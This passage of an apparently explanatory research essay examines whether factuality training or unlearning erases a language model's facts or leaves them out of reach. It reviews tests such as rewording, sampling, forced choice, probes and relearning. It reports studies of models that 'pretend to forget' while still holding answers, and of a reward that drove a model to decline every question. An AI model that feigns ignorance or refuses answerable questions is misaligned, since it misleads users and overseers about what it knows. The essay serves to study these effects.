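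The run on unrelated data can wait until a score falls. Extra seeds can wait too if the question is whether one model is safe to release, but a paper that recommends a training method needs at least three. Several checkpoints and a reserved set of final questions take so little effort that there is no good reason to leave them out.

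## When forced accuracy falls: lost facts or facts out of reach

Suppose a model's forced accuracy falls from 20% to 17% after factuality training, while accuracy in a control run on unrelated data stays level. The factuality training probably caused the fall, but we don't know whether it erased facts from the parameters or left them there and made the model unable to produce them when asked.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model stores a fact separately from whether it can recall it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, testing each fact in several ways. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the answer after reading the passage leading up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it can also answer four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these ask in the original direction (where did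 Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly.

The definitions account for part of the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks that include the passage, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that passed each question for 90% of the facts, with independent failures, would pass all four for only 66%. But the definitions don't explain why models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, yet did equally well on both when they could pick the answer from a list.

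A user who asks a question only once can't tell a lost fact from an unreachable one. Rewording the question or asking the model to reason may bring back an unreachable fact, but a lost one has to come from another source. Developers may need only a better prompt or a little more training to recover an unreachable fact, while restoring a lost one means going back to an earlier checkpoint or teaching the model the fact again. The difference also matters when developers want a model to forget something, for instance to protect someone's privacy, because a fact that is only out of reach can still leak. Research on unlearning therefore uses several of the checks below.

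### Follow-up checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The checks start from the questions that the original model got right and the trained model gets wrong. As with a known set, the tester first needs a new baseline, because the trained model will get some of these right by luck when asked again. If it gets 15 of 80 right on a second try with exactly the same prompt, then getting 18 right with a new prompt shows almost no recovery, while getting 50 right shows a lot.

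Each check can also give a false positive, meaning that it seems to find a fact the model doesn't hold. A second list helps to detect this. It should contain similar questions that the original model never answered correctly. If a check "recovers" as many of those as of the lost facts, it is probably picking up guesses. (This comparison is a little too strict, because the original model may have encoded some facts that it never managed to state.)

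#### Other wordings and worked examples

The tester can reword each question, ask it in reverse, or add a few worked examples before it. If the model then answers correctly more often than the baseline and the second list would predict, it still has the fact. The passage that Calderon and colleagues use to test encoding is the most helpful prompt of this kind, but a passage can also reveal the answer to a model that never learned the fact.

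Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, show how much a question's wording can matter. They tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. One method they used, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations on the target topic. In one version of the experiment, direct questions that named the disaster revealed only one of the 25 facts after RMU. Adding indirect questions, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986", raised the total to 20. Reverse questions revealed all 25. RMU had apparently tied the forgetting to the topic's name and left most of the facts in place.

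Peleg and colleagues' test was lenient, though, because it used 15 wordings of each question and counted a fact as known if any of them produced the right answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries 54% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain the results on the indirect questions, because lucky guesses should have turned up among the 15 direct wordings too. The reverse questions are weaker evidence because they supply the detail and ask for the event, so a model that replied "Challenger" to any question about a space shuttle accident would do very well.

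#### Many samples per question

If training cuts the chance of a right answer from 70% to 5%, the model's most likely answer will usually be wrong. But in 100 samples, the right answer will appear about five times, and the chance of seeing it at least once is over 99%. Sampling can therefore find facts that training has greatly weakened but not erased.

A model that knows nothing about a person will also name the right occupation in about 5% of samples if it picks at random from 20 common ones. To check for such guessing, the tester can ask for the occupations of invented people. If "composer" comes up in 5% of replies about a real composer and almost never for invented people, the model probably still knows something about the real composer. If it comes up in 5% of replies about invented people too, the correct replies are no evidence of such knowledge.

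A model may still know a fact even if the right answer never appears in its samples. When Yang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, the models learned to answer a few questions whose right answer had not appeared in any of 128 samples, though some of their correct answers may have been guesses.

#### The rank of the correct answer

With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can look for the correct answer directly. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, which the ICLR conference published in 2026, propose a measure called Hits@k. At the point where the model is about to answer, they list the k tokens it considers most likely and check whether any of them matches the correct answer:

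Hits@k = number of questions with a match in the top k / number of questions

The tests covered nine models and used facts about general topics, films and books. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on general facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

| Measure | Best-known subjects (%) | Middle group (%) | Least-known subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, "unsure" allowed | 9.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
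| Answered correctly, "unsure" filtered out | 13.6 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| Hits@5 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 36.9 |
| Hits@10 | 61.3 | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| Hits@50 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| Hits@100 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that models hold far more facts than their answers reveal. (Their main text says that this model rises from 17.2% at k = 1 to 57.9% at k = 5, but their detailed results put Hits@5 at 48.3% or lower.)

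The upper figures are a doubtful measure of knowledge because the matching is so loose. A token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "evolution" would match "Sarajevo". With 100 tokens to choose from, accidental matches must be common. Qwen2 1.5B reached 75.3% at k = 100 on the best-known subjects but answered only 1.2% of those questions correctly. Tao and colleagues defend the measure by noting that the gap appears in every domain and ranks models differently than accuracy does, but neither observation rules out accidental matches.

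A stricter version would accept only a token that begins the correct answer, and would score a wrong answer of the same type in the same way, such as Belgrade instead of Sarajevo. It would also compare the model before and after training. If Sarajevo was the first choice before training and is now third, while Belgrade stays around 50th, the model still has the fact but recalls it less strongly. If Sarajevo now ranks no higher than other cities the model might name, the model may have lost the fact.

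The second row of the table is better evidence, since it counts answers the model actually wrote. The prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. In a second run, Tao and colleagues filtered out "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most likely remaining token, and let the model continue. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy on the best-known DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. For Mistral 7B, it rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. On questions about films, the gains ranged from 0 to 6.5 points.

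Some of the extra right answers will be guesses, but the larger gains suggest that offering "unsure" as an option can stop a model from giving correct answers to factual questions, as Ling and colleagues found with logic problems. For a model like Llama 3 70B, adding that option to the prompt could halve the score without any forgetting.

#### Forced choice with rotated options

A model may recognize an answer that it can no longer produce. A forced-choice question tests for this by listing the correct answer among several wrong ones and not letting the model refuse.

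In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Binary RAR, use forced-answer tests to separate refusal from forgetting. They first taught Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, about invented people with photographs and biographies. Then they tried to make it forget some of these people. They asked it 120 questions about those people, once allowing refusals and once requiring a letter from A to D.

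| Intervention | Right, refusals allowed (%) | Refused (%) | Right, forced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| Instruction to reply "I don't know" | 0.0 | 100.0 | 43.3 |
| Steering the activations towards refusal | 0.0 | 92.5 | 45.8 |
| FASD (their own method) | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.8 |

The instruction and the steering don't change the parameters, so every fact must still be there. Forced choice recovers many of them, but not all. After the usual correction for guessing, which alone would score 25%, the model seems to know 52% of the answers with no intervention and only 24% to 28% with one. A model that had lost nothing appeared to lose about half its knowledge, even though the test ruled out refusal. This is a strong reason not to treat a lower forced-choice score as proof that facts were erased.

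The closest case to factuality training is a version of FASD that trained the model to refuse but left out the part that suppresses the correct answer. It scored 50.0% in forced choice.

FASD's 15.8% is below the 25% expected by chance, which can be a sign of remaining knowledge rather than better forgetting. A model with no information about the answer will pick it about a quarter of the time, so a model that picks it less often must have some information that distinguishes the answer from the other options. A model that always ranks the correct answer last would score zero, and anyone could recover every fact by taking its least likely option. Chen, Wen and colleagues call this "anti-knowledge".

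Blind guessing would produce 19 or fewer right answers out of 120 only about 1% of the time, so the low score needs an explanation. Chen, Wen and colleagues found that the model ranked the correct option first 19 times, second and third 36 times each, and last 29 times. Always picking the model's last-ranked option would therefore be right 24% of the time, no better than chance. Ruling out its first choice and guessing among the other three would be right about 28% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

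They also rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. Average accuracy was then 27.7%, so the low score came at least partly from the order of the options. Without the rotation, a reader might have mistaken a preference for certain letters for evidence of hidden knowledge.

But another of their results suggests that some knowledge survived. On a separate set of reworded questions with altered photographs of the same people, the FASD model scored 40.0%, down from 60.8% before unlearning but still well above chance. The suppression seems to have depended partly on the particular questions and images used in training, much as RMU's depended on the name of the disaster.

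Forced choice gives a false positive when the wrong options are easy to rule out, for instance when only one of four names fits the nationality in the question. Testers can check for this with questions about invented people, on which a model that was not trained on facts about them should score about 25%. For real facts, they can use the second list, which contains questions the original model never got right.

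#### Classifiers trained on internal activations

The next check uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a question, rather than its answers. A tester can train a small classifier to predict the correct answer from these activations. If the classifier succeeds on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the answer.

The classifier may learn the answers itself. For example, a classifier trained to predict people's country of birth could learn that surnames ending in "-ović" usually belong to people from the former Yugoslavia. Because the activations encode how a name is spelled, it would then classify many Bosnians correctly even if the language model stores no facts about them. Testing on new people doesn't solve the problem, since the same pattern works for them too.

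The tester can check for this with invented people who have realistic surnames. If the classifier is as confident about an invented Sokolović as about the real one, it is relying on the name. The tester should also train the same kind of classifier on the original model's activations, because only a drop from that baseline suggests a loss. Even a clean positive result shows only that the information is present, not that the model could ever use it to answer.

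Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked inside models without this kind of classifier. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to reply "forgot" when the prompt marked the answer to a question as something to forget. The models' middle layers still predicted the correct answer, and "forgot" replaced it only at the final layer. The researchers describe this as pretending to forget.

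The result fits the idea that a model can withhold a fact at the last moment, but it may not show recall. The prompt has to contain "Paris" to mark it as something to forget, so the middle layers might have been copying the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it from the parameters. An ordinary question about the Eiffel Tower would avoid that problem.

#### Brief retraining

The most demanding check is a relearning test. The tester divides the lost facts into two groups, retrains the model briefly on one, and tests it on the other. Suppose 200 facts seem lost, and retraining on 100 of them raises the model's accuracy on the other 100 from 10% to 60%. The retraining didn't include those other facts, so the model must have had most of them already.

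A model's score on a task can fall because the model no longer uses knowledge it still has. Researchers who study continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, call this *spurious forgetting*. A little further training restores the score.

The retraining can teach the answers by accident if the groups overlap. PopQA includes questions about which city is a country's capital and which country a city is the capital of, so one group could contain the answer to a question in the other. The tester should divide the facts by subject and keep linked subjects in the same group. Retraining can also teach the model which answers are common. If accuracy rises from 10% to 30% on the lost facts and from 2% to 22% on facts the original model never knew, better guessing could explain the whole gain.

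The test can also fail in the other direction. If the facts are gone, retraining on them teaches the model new facts, which can damage others. It is safer to start by retraining on questions the trained model still answers correctly, since these teach it little that is new. If lost answers then return, the model probably still had the facts but couldn't reach them.

### How well three reported losses stand up

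No check can prove that a model has lost a fact, because a better prompt or a longer search might still find it. The case for loss gets stronger as more checks fail to find the fact, and stronger still if a known cause would be expected to erase facts. Three recent papers report damage that could be relevant to factuality training, though their evidence differs considerably.

#### Learning new facts

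Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, provide the best evidence of damage to facts a model already knows. They asked models each question 20 times with different worked examples. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts.

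Accuracy on those test facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the format of the task, then fell to 78% as it began to learn the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy ended at 96%. So training on the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Larger models showed the same pattern.

A second experiment helps explain why. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names, and by no more than 4 with the codes. Partly realistic names had effects in between. A shortage of storage space should have caused similar damage with names and codes, since the number of facts was the same.

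Their explanation treats the model's memory as one shared store, in which similar subjects have overlapping representations. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on Milan is roughly

change in Milan's score for a country = learning rate × push towards that country × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The overlap is large for Bergadena and tiny for a code. After enough such changes, the model can answer Greece instead of Italy for Milan.

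On this account, however, the old link between Milan and Italy is still in the store. Italy may simply have dropped to second place, which is closer to a fact out of reach than to an erased one. Checking the rank of the old answers would be an easy way to find out. Kaplan and colleagues concede that some of the errors may come from worse recall and not from loss. They measured how far the model's internal representations of the test subjects moved during training, and found more movement with realistic names than with codes. But that doesn't show whether the answers were still recoverable. (After a million new facts, the interference might bury an old answer so deeply that the distinction no longer matters much.)

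The damage was smaller with ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies, the model's accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points lower than at the start. It was 7.4 points below the peak, but that comparison exaggerates the damage because the peak is the highest of many measurements across all the runs.

Factuality training that teaches many new answers could cause the same damage. This may partly explain why plain fine-tuning on correct answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on CRAG. Binary RAR never shows the model the right answers, so it should be much less likely to cause this damage. It also has a KL penalty, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a similar penalty cut the 15-point fall to about 2 points.

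#### Memorizing reinforced errors

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model false facts. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models on factual questions with a reward that depended only on the final answer. A model might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and give the right answer. The reward then reinforces the whole reply, including the mistake.

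They collected false statements from rewarded replies and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as the "correct" option. Over the rest of training, the models chose these statements an average of 4.83 points more often than just before the reward. For similar statements from questions that weren't in the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models remembered false statements almost equally well whether or not they had retracted them. They also became 7.23 points less likely to abstain when asked about rewarded errors.

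Atmakuru and Goyal used two of the checks above, forced choice and the model's probabilities. The probability of the reinforced errors rose sharply after the reward, so the effect doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format. A general change in the model's confidence is unlikely to explain the rise, because the probability of the comparison statements did not rise sharply.

But a model that has learned these false facts has not necessarily lost true ones. The other options in each question were plausible alternatives written by another model, and they were not guaranteed to include the truth. A model could therefore pick the false statement and still know the true one. In the same study, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose by 3.22 points on average over two rounds of training. To show that the errors displaced true facts, a tester would have to ask about the true version of each false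 statement before and after training.

The finding is still a warning for factuality training that lets the model reason but grades only its answer. Most of the experiments also had no KL penalty, so the effect may be smaller with one.

#### A fall in reasoning scores

The weakest evidence of loss comes from *KARL*, by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with several rewards, then tested its reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult, varied tasks. One of the rewards was the standard three-valued TruthRL reward. Their own method, KARL, is designed to reward abstention only when none of the model's sampled replies to a question is right.

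| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 33.6 | 2.1 |
| Credit only for a correct answer | 63.2 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 53.4 | 18.5 | 28.1 |
| KARL | 62.5 | 26.2 | 11.3 |

Gao and colleagues describe the 10.9-point fall under the three-valued reward as a significant drop in accuracy, and say that KARL avoids degrading the model's reasoning. But these are free-mode scores, and abstention rose by 26 points at the same time. The model would match its old score if it answered the declined questions and got about 39% of them right. Before training, it was right on 66% of the questions it attempted, so 39% is quite plausible even if it mostly declined the harder ones. On BBH tasks with only two possible answers, random guessing would get about half right.

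Two other results also suggest that the model was withholding answers. The run that gave credit only for correct answers used the same training method and never abstained on BBH. Its score there ended only 1.1 points below the starting score. On the GSM8K maths problems, the three-valued reward raised the share of correct answers from 83.7% to 85.5%, which would be surprising if that reward had damaged the model's reasoning in general.

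In one run by Gao and colleagues that used a small batch size, the three-valued reward soon led the model to abstain on every question, so its free-mode accuracy fell to zero.
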